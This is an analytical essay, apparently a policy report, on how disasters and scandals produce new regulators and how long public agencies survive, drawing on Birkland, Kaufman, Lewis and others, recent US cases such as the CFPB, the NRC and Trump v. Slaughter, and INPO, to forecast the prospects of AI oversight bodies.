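Thomas Birkland has done much of the research on whether focusing events lead to new policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using hearings to measure attention. Because he selected disasters rather than laws, his evidence includes disasters that drew little response.

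Congress responded differently to earthquakes and hurricanes. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers used congressional hearings to argue for better building standards and more research. No comparable group of experts pressed for prevention after hurricanes, and the discussion stayed mostly on relief. Nuclear accidents also drew attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power were so entrenched that they argued over accidents such as Three Mile Island without settling much.

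The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is the clearest case of an event that changed the law. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether federal law should override the coastal states' stricter rules. Seventeen months after the spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which largely let the states keep those rules. The bills and organised supporters already existed, and the spill made it much harder for the oil industry to argue that its precautions were adequate. But the act relied mainly on the Coast Guard and other existing agencies.

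Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) covers aviation security. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which many people at first took for a bombing, each led to an official commission and new legislation. Some of the measures were still unfinished in September 2001. After the attacks that month, Congress took up many of the same ideas and within ten weeks created a new agency to run airport screening. The scale of the harm partly explains the difference, but a ready proposal and weakened opposition also mattered, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest.

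The lags in this table run from the event to the legal act that created the body or the new duties.

| Event | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Transportation Security Administration, by statute | 2 months |
| Enron bankruptcy, December 2001 | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, by statute | 8 months |
| Lehman Brothers collapse, September 2008 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by statute | 22 months |
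| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | Three bodies to replace the offshore drilling regulator, by order of the interior secretary | 1 month |
| Equifax data breach, disclosed September 2017 | No new federal body | – |
| Cambridge Analytica scandal, March 2018 | No new federal body | – |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | No new federal body, but new duties for the existing aviation regulator | 21 months |

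Enron alone may not have been enough to create the audit oversight board. A Senate committee had approved a strong bill by mid-June 2002, and a week later the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted misreporting billions of dollars. The full Senate then passed the bill with no votes against. The consumer bureau also had an earlier draft, in a 2007 article by the law professor Elizabeth Warren. Unlike most proposals, it had the backing of a party that held the presidency and large majorities in both chambers. The bureau opened a year after the law passed, nearly three years after the crisis.

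Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Members of Congress later wrote bills for a federal privacy agency, but privacy legislation stalled over whether it should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. The existing consumer protection regulator fined Facebook $5 billion, which may have reduced the pressure to create a new one. California voters did create a state privacy agency in 2020.

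Because these are famous cases, the table cannot show how often a scandal leads to a new body. A history of only successful reforms is even less able to show this. For example, if a country has 100 scandals and its legislature creates a new body after ten of them, plus two more without any scandal, then 10 per cent of scandals led to a new body. A historian who studies only the 12 bodies would find a scandal behind 83 per cent of them, and might conclude that scandals produce regulators. Until a legislature acts on the 2026 hacking incidents involving AI agents, the relevant figure for them is the share of all scandals that lead to a new body.

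### From a base rate to a forecast

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened. The share of bills that pass is a poor base rate for a proposal, because one proposal can produce many bills. Sponsors often introduce the same text in both chambers and again in the next Congress. Ten proposals introduced in both chambers in each of three Congresses make 60 bills. If three of the ten proposals eventually pass, the success rate is 5 per cent per bill and 30 per cent per proposal.

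Sponsors introduce many bills to state a position and do not expect them to pass. LegiScan lists bills in the current Congress to terminate the Department of Education and to abolish the Internal Revenue Service. Such bills lower the average passage rate but are not evidence of how likely a proposal is to pass when its sponsors are trying to negotiate it through a committee.

Other bills become law as part of larger ones. *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024) counts 34 laws from 10,762 measures in 2023, but notes that this excludes bills enacted as part of other legislation. A government spending law included the aviation safety reforms that followed the 737 MAX crashes, and the annual defence act passed at the start of 2021 created a federal office to coordinate AI policy. Laws can also get longer as their number falls. *Congress's productive 2025* (Tauberer, 2025) counts 1,976 pages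 of new law for a year in which Congress passed few separate acts.

For these reasons, 1.7 per cent is too low for a serious proposal. However, the uncontested bills about clinics and coins raise that average, and a proposal for a new regulator is never uncontested. About 5 per cent per Congress seems a reasonable starting point for a seriously pursued proposal, though this is a judgement and someone else could defend 3 or 8 per cent.

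Sponsorship is the easiest factor to adjust for. Quorum's *115th Congress On Pace to Enact Most Bills Since 2008* (2018) found that nearly 4 per cent of bills with both a Republican and a Democratic cosponsor were passing, probably at least twice the rate for all bills at the time. Part of that gap exists because uncontroversial bills attract cosponsors from both parties, so adding a cosponsor from the other party to a contested bill will improve its chances by less than the gap.

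Committee control matters more, since a chair can decline to schedule a bill. Sam Graves, who chaired the House transportation committee in the 118th Congress, sponsored 17 bills, and four of them (24 per cent) became law as separate acts, about 18 times the average rate. But he was also the most effective Republican in the House by one academic measure, and many of his bills dealt with programmes that Congress has to renew anyway. A forecaster should therefore use a much smaller multiplier for an ordinary chair.

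There is no comparable figure for the effect of industry position. Based on Wilson's argument about concentrated costs, opposition from the main developers should lower the odds of adoption a good deal, and their support for the actual text should raise them somewhat.

These adjustments are easiest to combine as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 5 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. The multipliers below are illustrative judgements informed by the figures above.

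| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Both parties: × 2 | One party: × 0.7 |
| Committee | Chair backs the bill: × 4 | Chair opposes it: × 0.2 |
| Industry | Main developers support the text: × 1.5 | They oppose it: × 0.4 |
| Combined | × 12 | × 0.056 |
| Resulting chance | 39% | 0.3% |

The favourable result is too high. Chairs tend to back bills that already have support from both parties and little industry resistance, so multiplying by all three factors counts some of the same information twice. Halving the combined multiplier to 6 gives 24 per cent. If the proposal is for a new agency rather than new duties for an existing one, halving the odds again gives about 14 per cent.

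Forecasts also need updating when Congress changes. Pending bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats then take over the committees in both chambers while a Republican remains president, as Crowell & Moring point out. A Democratic sponsor whose bill never got a hearing may soon chair the committee that decides on it, which could raise the bill's odds several times over. The president can still veto the bill, so forecasters should raise their estimate for passage through committee by more than their estimate for enactment.

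## Statistical studies of how long public bodies last

For much of the twentieth century, political scientists assumed that government agencies almost never die. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) was one of the first studies to test this. Kaufman compared the units of the US executive departments that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 421 units on the two lists, 27 had ended. He concluded that agencies seldom die, and that they are created and die in spurts.

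### The missing agencies

Kaufman compared a list of agencies from 1923 with one from 1973, which made agencies look more durable than they were. As Lewis points out, an agency founded in 1935 and closed in 1946 is on neither list. Every agency on the 1973 list still existed, so all 27 closures Kaufman counted came from the 1923 list, about 15 per cent of which had gone by 1973.

The error can be very large. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year for fifty years, and each has a 5 per cent chance of closing in any year. About 180 of the 500 will still exist at the end. A researcher who looks only at the first and last years will find those 180 and miss the roughly 320 that closed.

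Even the 15 per cent figure is probably too low for new bodies, because the agencies on the 1923 list had already survived their early years. Kaufman also looked only at units inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent agencies.

### American agencies created after 1945

To avoid this problem, Lewis followed agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, to find 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 per cent) had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 per cent, but Lewis's abstract gives 62 per cent.

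Lewis does not count a mere change of name as the end of an agency, but he does count some endings that the agency's supporters would have welcomed. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies. Lewis counts all four as having ended, although people who wanted stronger enforcement got more than they had before. In almost every case, another agency took over the functions of the one that ended. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, passed its remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. So although 59 per cent of the organisations ended, a much smaller share of government tasks did.

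Lewis then asked what raises or lowers an agency's hazard rate. He used a Cox model, a standard method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes with age. The model can also include agencies that still existed in 1997. For example, an agency created in 1990 had lasted at least seven years by then, and the model uses that information without assuming when the agency will end.

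In this model, a coefficient b multiplies the hazard by e^b. The coefficient for agencies created by statute is −0.73, which multiplies their hazard by 0.48, so Lewis concludes that they are about half as likely to end as agencies created by executive action. If half of the agencies created by executive action survived ten years, about 72 per cent (0.5^0.48) of those created by statute would survive that long.

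Besides the 67 per cent rise under a president of another party, mentioned earlier, Lewis found that the hazard roughly doubles when one party holds both the presidency and Congress. An agency's defenders are then less likely to control a branch that can block its closure. A change of party in the House of Representatives alone has no clear effect. War multiplies the hazard by about 2.6, as presidents reorganise the government to fight it.

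An agency is most at risk of termination when one party had full control of government at its creation and the other has full control now. Lewis reports that this raises the hazard by 236 per cent. He seems to have added the percentages for separate effects, but effects in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying the effects implied by his published coefficients gives a hazard about five times as high as when government was divided at the agency's creation and is similarly divided now, an increase of nearly 400 per cent. Lewis himself estimates that such agencies are about 20 per cent less likely to last ten years.

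The Bureau of Agricultural Economics shows how a change of president can end an agency. It had annoyed members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices and with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. When Dwight Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary closed it and divided its work between two other agencies. An AI testing institute that publishes unwelcome results could make enemies in a similar way.

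In the other case, investigations in 1950 and 1951 found improper outside influence over loans made by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties accepted the findings, but Democrats wanted to put the agency under a single administrator and Republicans wanted to abolish it. A scandal can thus prompt politicians to reconsider an agency, and what happens to it then can depend on which party is in power.

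### A worked survival model

Lewis's 2004 article estimates how long agencies live according to their design. With Lewis's formula, anyone can calculate an agency's survival probability after t years:

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − u) / 1.39)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and ln t is the natural logarithm of the agency's age. The number 1.39 measures how widely the lifetimes of similar agencies vary. The value of u depends on the agency's design, and e^u is the agency's median lifetime in years.

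An ordinary agency created by executive action starts with u = 2.26. Each feature then adds or subtracts something:

- creation by statute: +0.49
- regulatory work: +0.94
- leadership by a board or commission: −0.69
- fixed terms for its leaders: +0.43
- a limit on how many of its leaders may come from one party: +1.16
- a temporary mission: −1.50

For a statutory regulator with a single head, u is 2.26 + 0.49 + 0.94 = 3.69. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and (2.30 − 3.69) / 1.39 is −1.00. About 16 per cent of a bell curve lies below −1.00, so the chance of surviving ten years is 84 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other designs, with all unlisted features set to zero.

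| Type of body | u | Median life | Alive after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, executive-created | 0.76 | 2 years | 13% | 3% |
| Ordinary, executive-created | 2.26 | 10 years | 49% | 21% |
| Statutory regulatory commission without fixed terms or party balance | 3.00 | 20 years | 69% | 39% |
| Statutory regulator with a single head | 3.69 | 40 years | 84% | 58% |
| Statutory regulatory commission with fixed terms and party balance | 4.59 | 98 years | 95% | 80% |

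A commission without the protections that commissions usually have thus does worse than a single-headed regulator. Lewis suggests this is because official reports on government management have often criticised commissions as slow and unable to plan, which makes them easy targets.

These percentages only illustrate what the model implies, and some are uncertain. Just 23 agencies in the data had a party-balance rule. Given the 95 per cent margin of error on that rule's effect alone, the ten-year figure for the best-protected commission could be anywhere from 81 to 99 per cent. The median of 98 years is an extrapolation, since no agency in the data was older than 52.

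The survival figures also depend on the period studied. Presidents lost their reorganisation authority in the 1980s, which would make the figures somewhat too low for a new agency. Other changes since 2025 would have the opposite effect.

It is also unclear which row applies to an AI body. A temporary task force set up by a president resembles the first row, and a testing institute that a department creates by itself, such as CAISI, resembles the second. But an institute that tests models and advises companies also partly resembles the research institutions and advisory bodies that Lewis left out. Without a better estimate, the 49 per cent is a reasonable first guess.

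Lewis also found a form of protection that the table omits. Thirty-nine agencies escaped normal review by the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. Some were legally allowed to bypass it, while others were government corporations or belonged to Congress or the courts. He estimates that close to 60 per cent of these agencies would survive fifty years, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The group is mixed, so the gap cannot all be due to budget rules, but it suggests that a regulator's founders should care at least as much about who handles its money as about fixed terms.

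### Age and deficits

In the log-normal model, an agency's risk of being abolished first rises with age and later falls. Older theories disagree about whether this is true of real agencies. Anthony Downs thought a new agency is most at risk at the start, before it has won supporters. Theories of insulation suggest an agency is safest when new, since the coalition that created it is strongest then and weakens later.

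Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed instead that politicians do not know at first whether a new agency is competent and loyal. They learn mostly from occasional failures that reach the news, and they wait for more evidence before closing an agency because doing so is costly and hard to undo. On this account, few agencies would close in their first year, more would close once politicians had seen some of them fail, and those that survived this period would be fairly safe.

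They tested this on nearly 400 agencies from Lewis's data and found that the hazard of termination rises and then falls, but they give inconsistent figures for when it peaks. The peak is at five years in the abstract, twelve in the conclusion, and either two or five in a version of the analysis that estimates each year separately.

The evidence that a public body's risk of ending falls after its fifth year is stronger than the evidence that the risk rises before then. In the year-by-year estimates, the odds of ending in the fifth year are about twice those in the first, but a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if the true risks were equal. The risks are significantly lower in years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16. The estimates for years 17 to 19 are high again, though imprecise. Most AI oversight bodies date from 2023 or later, so they are now at the ages when the risk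 looks highest.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that budget deficits protect agencies, which is surprising because politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. But closing an agency saves little, because the government normally keeps the agency's duties. It also has to pay severance, move the work and sometimes win over the agency's defenders with other spending. In their Cox model, a deficit about $100 billion larger, in 1995 dollars, is associated with a hazard of closure roughly a third lower. The effect shrinks and loses statistical significance in that model when they account for the number of new agencies created each year. Recent American deficits have also been far larger than any in the data. Divided government protects agencies too, which agrees with Lewis's own finding.

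### Other countries, other kinds of body

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed 2,059 US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. A programme is a stream of spending for a purpose, and one agency may run dozens. The study found that Congress was more likely to end or shrink a programme when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from what it was when the programme was created. Lewis found that a change in the House alone had little effect on agencies. Both results can be right, because Congress controls spending directly, while presidents do much of the reorganising of agencies.

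In Britain, ministers can close many public bodies without a new law. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016) studied executive agencies, the units that deliver services for British departments, from 1989 to 2012. They found that agencies that missed their published performance targets were not closed sooner. The risk of closure was higher under a new minister who had not created the agency, especially if it was getting a lot of media attention. Missing a target is a crude measure of performance, and a disaster might still have raised the risk. Even so, the study offers little evidence that good work would keep an AI institute open.

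Greasley and Hanretty found that British public bodies were less likely to end if their purpose was to make a government's promises believable, as with regulators. Ministers who close such a body lose some of the trust of the investors and companies that relied on it. This agrees with Lewis's finding that American regulators outlive other agencies, even though Britain lacks most of the obstacles to legislation that protect American agencies.

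There are also limits to how far a public body's original design can protect it. Arjen Boin and colleagues studied organisations that Franklin Roosevelt's government created during the New Deal of the 1930s. They found that initial design features affected survival, but that their effects differed across the stages of an organisation's life. A feature that protects a body in its first few years may therefore do little for it later. Boin and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to adapt matters as much as clever design.

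Their later work complicates that conclusion. In a study of 142 independent federal agencies, they found that agencies that actively changed their missions were more likely to end, while agencies that stayed the same were not significantly safer. But an agency may change its mission because it is already in trouble, so the change may not be what put it at risk. They also found that these agencies' survival depended on how many similar organisations existed at the time. They were testing the theory that similar bodies compete for limited money and attention. If that theory applies to AI, a government that creates several overlapping safety bodies should expect to lose some of them.

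Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classified international economic organisations by what they were doing. It found that about 52 per cent were alive and functioning, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress on their mandates. A count of formal endings would have included the zombies as survivors and put survival at about 90 per cent. Organisations stayed alive and functioning when they could attract good staff and had some freedom from their member states.

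International organisations are easier to neglect than national agencies because no single government is responsible for them, so the 38 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for a domestic regulator. But the gap between 90 and 52 per cent is much larger than most differences researchers have found between agency designs.

### Would these bodies have lasted anyway?

A body may get a statute because many people want it, and may last for the same reason. In that case, the statute itself does little to help the body last, and giving one to an unpopular body would not keep it from being abolished.

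Suppose that a well-supported agency has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a poorly supported one has a 50 per cent chance, whatever their legal form. If 80 per cent of statutory agencies and 30 per cent of executive-created ones are well supported, then 82 per cent of statutory agencies and 62 per cent of executive-created ones will last ten years. A researcher who cannot measure support will wrongly attribute the 20-point difference to the statute.

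To address this objection, Lewis compared agencies with similar kinds of work, allowed for whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress when each agency began, and ran a version that allowed for the year of creation. The protective effect of insulation remained. But he acknowledges that he had no measure of how strongly the groups an agency serves support it, which would have been ideal. Kaufman had found no difference between statutory and executive-created agencies, although his sample was poorly suited to detecting one.

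At least part of the link between having a statute and lasting longer must be causal, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. The case for fixed terms and party balance is weaker, since they hardly hinder abolition and Congress tends to give them to bodies it already wants to protect. In forecasting how long an AI body will last, it would be sensible to accept most of the advantage Lewis finds for a statute and perhaps half of the advantage he finds for these two features, though his data cannot confirm that the right share is half.

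### Firing commissioners

American law has since taken away much of the protection that fixed terms were supposed to provide. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, serve seven-year terms, and by statute a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these causes. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

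Slaughter sued, but in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the restriction on firing commissioners is unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who use it on his behalf. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection and that Congress had relied on when it designed later commissions.

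The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections against removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove their members at will too. The court treated writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing on the government's behalf as uses of executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

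An AI regulator with the power to fine developers would almost certainly fall under the new rule. A body that only investigates or advises might not, since the justices left room for protecting officials who exercise no executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI body real authority and giving its leaders secure terms.

Party-balance rules also protect commissions much less than they did, because a president can now fire the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. The rules limit how many seats one party may hold but do not require a president to fill the rest. If neither fixed terms nor party balance still protects a commission, its chance of surviving ten years in the worked model falls from 95 per cent to 69 per cent. A single-headed regulator's chance is 84 per cent, so the case for choosing a commission is much weaker than it was.

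A drop of 26 points is probably too large. It assumes that the two features caused the full effect the model estimates, although well-supported bodies were more likely to have them in the first place. Fixed terms also gave only partial protection. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast which found that presidents needed only about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments, a wait that the ruling shortens to a few days.

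The ruling also weakens Lewis's explanation for why insulated agencies last, which is that they stay close to what Congress wants. A commission whose members fear dismissal will move towards what the president wants. Congress may then have less reason to defend the commission, but a president who controls it may also have less reason to close it. Nobody has data yet on which effect is stronger. The ruling may eventually help researchers find out, because it removed protection against dismissal from many commissions at once, whether or not they had strong support.

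Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service mentions rules that require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act. These rules can backfire. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members left to decide cases. A hostile president could stop an AI commission's work the same way without closing it. Congress could also take back powers it gave commissions on the understanding that they would be independent, but Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that a president would probably veto such a bill.

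### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025

The treatment of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the best recent example of what a president can do to a statutory body without repealing its law. The bureau, which oversees consumer lending and other financial products, had strong formal protections because it was established by statute and funded by the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress. Its director had lost protection from dismissal in 2020, when the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law*. The bureau therefore entered 2025 in roughly the position that most commissions are in now.

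Trump had promised to abolish the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, announced plans to cut the staff by 90 per cent. A union of federal employees and several consumer groups sued, and in March a district judge, Amy Berman Jackson, temporarily barred the mass dismissals. A panel of appeal judges later sided with the administration, but their ruling never took effect because the full appeals court voted in December to rehear the case.

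The administration then tried to cut off the bureau's funding. Sneed (2025), in *Judge rebuffs Trump administration's latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog*, reports that Justice Department lawyers adopted a new reading of the law that made much less of the Federal Reserve's money available to the bureau. Officials told the court that the bureau would run out of funds in 2026. Jackson rejected this reading on 30 December and ordered the funding to continue. She noted that Vought had said in October that he expected to close the bureau within two or three months.

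In March 2026 a federal court in California also ruled that Vought had to request the bureau's funding, according to *A Win for Consumers* (2026) by NCRC, a coalition of community groups that was one of the plaintiffs. That month the administration proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). In June the appeals court refused to let the cut go ahead and returned the case to Jackson.

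Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, describes the proposed cut as about two-thirds, but a cut from 1,174 employees to 556 is 53 per cent. Cai probably measured from the beginning of 2025, when the bureau had about 1,700 employees, since 556 is about a third of that. If so, the bureau had already lost roughly 30 per cent of its staff while the courts were blocking mass dismissals.

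Other measures did not require a court's approval. Another regulator ended the lease on the bureau's headquarters six years early. In May 2026 the bureau announced that it would move all its staff to Washington, which Cai says is likely to make many resign. In June Trump nominated an outspoken critic of the bureau as its director.

Under Lewis's rule, the bureau had survived as of June 2026 and would count as a success for its founders. Its statute mattered because judges could enforce it, and the plan for a 90 per cent cut failed. But the founders wanted a regulator that supervises lenders, and staff who expect to lose their jobs or have to move across the country are poorly placed to do that. Judges can order an agency to keep its employees and request its money, but they can do much less to make its leaders pursue difficult cases.

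The survival figures therefore overstate the chance that an AI regulator will still be able to do its work. Under the model, a statutory regulator with a single head has an 84 per cent chance of existing after ten years. If a hostile president holds office for four of those years, and in each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the regulator unable to do its work, the chance that it both exists and can function after ten years is 0.84 × 0.95^4, or about 68 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption, since one bureau is too little evidence for a better estimate, and it may well be too low for a president who has campaigned on closing the regulator.

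The bureau also had supporters willing to defend it in court, including its employees' union and community groups that sued over its funding. The community groups could cite duties that Congress had written into law. A testing institute that a department created on its own authority would have fewer such duties for a court to enforce, so its supporters might have no case to bring if the minister moved its staff to other work.

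## Earlier bodies that regulated a technology

The US Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the start of 1985, although the survival estimates for insulated commissions suggest it should have been among the federal agencies most likely to last. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies set up in 1979 without legislation, still inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country. Histories of individual bodies can help explain such results because they show who wanted a body closed, who defended it and what each side could do.

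### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to put civilians in charge of a technology that the army had developed in secret. At first the government owned nearly everything the commission oversaw. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It also made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety (NRC, *Our History*).

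The five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both paid for reactor development and decided whether reactors were safe enough to license. Congress judged their success by the plants, which a strict safety rule could delay. The conflict became public in hearings on emergency cooling systems from January 1972 to July 1973. Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the cooling rules the commission was defending. A federal appeals court had already found in 1971 that the AEC was not properly applying a new environmental law.

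By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters wanted the separation because a regulator the public distrusted was becoming a burden on the industry. The 1973 oil embargo had also made the White House want a large agency for energy research. The White House memorandum *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), written to President Gerald Ford, names Representative Chet Holifield as the bill's sponsor. Holifield had been one of the Atomic Energy Commission's most loyal supporters in Congress for decades.

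After the AEC closed, its work passed to two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, took over the regulatory staff, the rulebook and the licences. The laboratories and weapons work went to a research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). Congress gave the NRC five members with fixed terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and protected them from dismissal without cause. The NRC's staff were still suspected of being too close to the industry, as most of them had worked for the AEC.

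The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced its first major test on 28 March 1979, when about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Jimmy Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power. Wellock and Boyle record that the NRC also survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

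Later threats came through the budget. Fees from nuclear companies cover most of the NRC's costs, but Congress must approve its spending every year. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) refers to a "near-death experience" in the 1990s. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who led the subcommittee that funded the agency, threatened a deep cut unless it changed how it regulated, and the NRC soon redesigned its inspections.

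### The NRC's independence since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reorganise, cut staff and rewrite all its regulations within 18 months. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) criticises the agency for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost, and makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission.

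The order partly restores the combination of duties that Congress separated in 1974. The resemblance is limited because the NRC neither pays for reactors nor builds them. The order also relies on a 2024 law in which Congress itself told the NRC not to restrict nuclear energy unnecessarily. But the order gives the agency a financial reason to hurry. It sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and enforces it by capping the hourly fees the NRC can collect. If a reviewer finds a problem late and needs more time, the agency may have to pay for that time itself.

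In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner. Hanson's term ran through 2029, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*. Hanson said that the president had fired him without cause. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer. Nuclear News' *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (2025) reported that the NRC had three commissioners and no acting chair in July.

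The NRC had five members again by January 2026, three Republicans and two Democrats, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission NRC Enters 2026* (2026). The limit on members from one party therefore still shapes the commission's membership, although the president could have left the Democratic seats empty. Commissioners' protection against dismissal is probably gone since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the NRC, like the FTC, writes binding rules and enforces them against companies. The Congressional Research Service's account of the ruling does not name the NRC.

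In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) describes less visible kinds of control. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them, and if the two sides cannot agree, the president decides. An Energy Department lawyer sits on the committee steering the agency's reform. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. The three spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check their claim. Two other officials said the president's representative at the agency had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific matter.

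White House control has not always made the NRC faster. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it in February 2026.

The staffing evidence is mixed. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which defends the reforms, summarises *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The NRC had 2,957 employees in July 2024 and 2,477 in June 2026, a fall of 16 per cent. The agency dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outside groups the auditors interviewed were not worried about safety or timely reviews. Freedom Bunker adds that the NRC had already shrunk by about 1,000 people from its peak of roughly 4,000 in 2010.

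Staff totals can hide a loss of experience, however. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Still, the NRC approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Quick approvals show that the agency can still process applications, but not that it can still refuse one.

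A better test of the NRC's independence will come when a developer asks it to license a reactor design that the Energy or Defense Department has already approved. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets applicants reuse those departments' data. The NRC says it will still review each project independently, but opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that the departments' judgement will replace its own. If the NRC sometimes sends such designs back, it will show that it is independent in practice.

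The NRC is also cutting back one of its internal checks. A rule it published in November 2026 limits its expert committee on reactor safety to the reviews required by law and ends the committee's regular reviews of the agency's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

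The NRC has survived with its statute, its licensing powers and most of its staff. The last two years look more like partial redirection than hollowing-out. In response to a congressman's question in April 2026, all five commissioners agreed that the NRC's independence was critical to the future of nuclear energy, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026).

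### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for several months, even to companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Electricity companies concluded that one badly run plant could ruin them all. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a nuclear plant joined, and members' dues fund the institute.

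The title of Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position. If 50 companies each had a 0.2 per cent chance per year of an accident that would shut down the whole industry, each would face a yearly shutdown risk of nearly 10 per cent, and about 98 per cent of that risk would come from the other 49. Each company therefore has good reason to care how the others train their operators. Federal law adds a direct cost, because every reactor owner has to contribute to a compensation fund if the damages from one accident exceed the responsible company's insurance.

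INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies who know what a well-run control room looks like and where managers tend to hide problems. INPO then grades the plant and reports the result to the company's chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how every company's plants scored. In Rees's account, embarrassment in front of their peers pushed executives to act when they might have ignored a technical report.

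The nuclear industry's jointly owned insurer would cover only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and it considered plants' INPO grades when setting premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore have trouble insuring its reactors.

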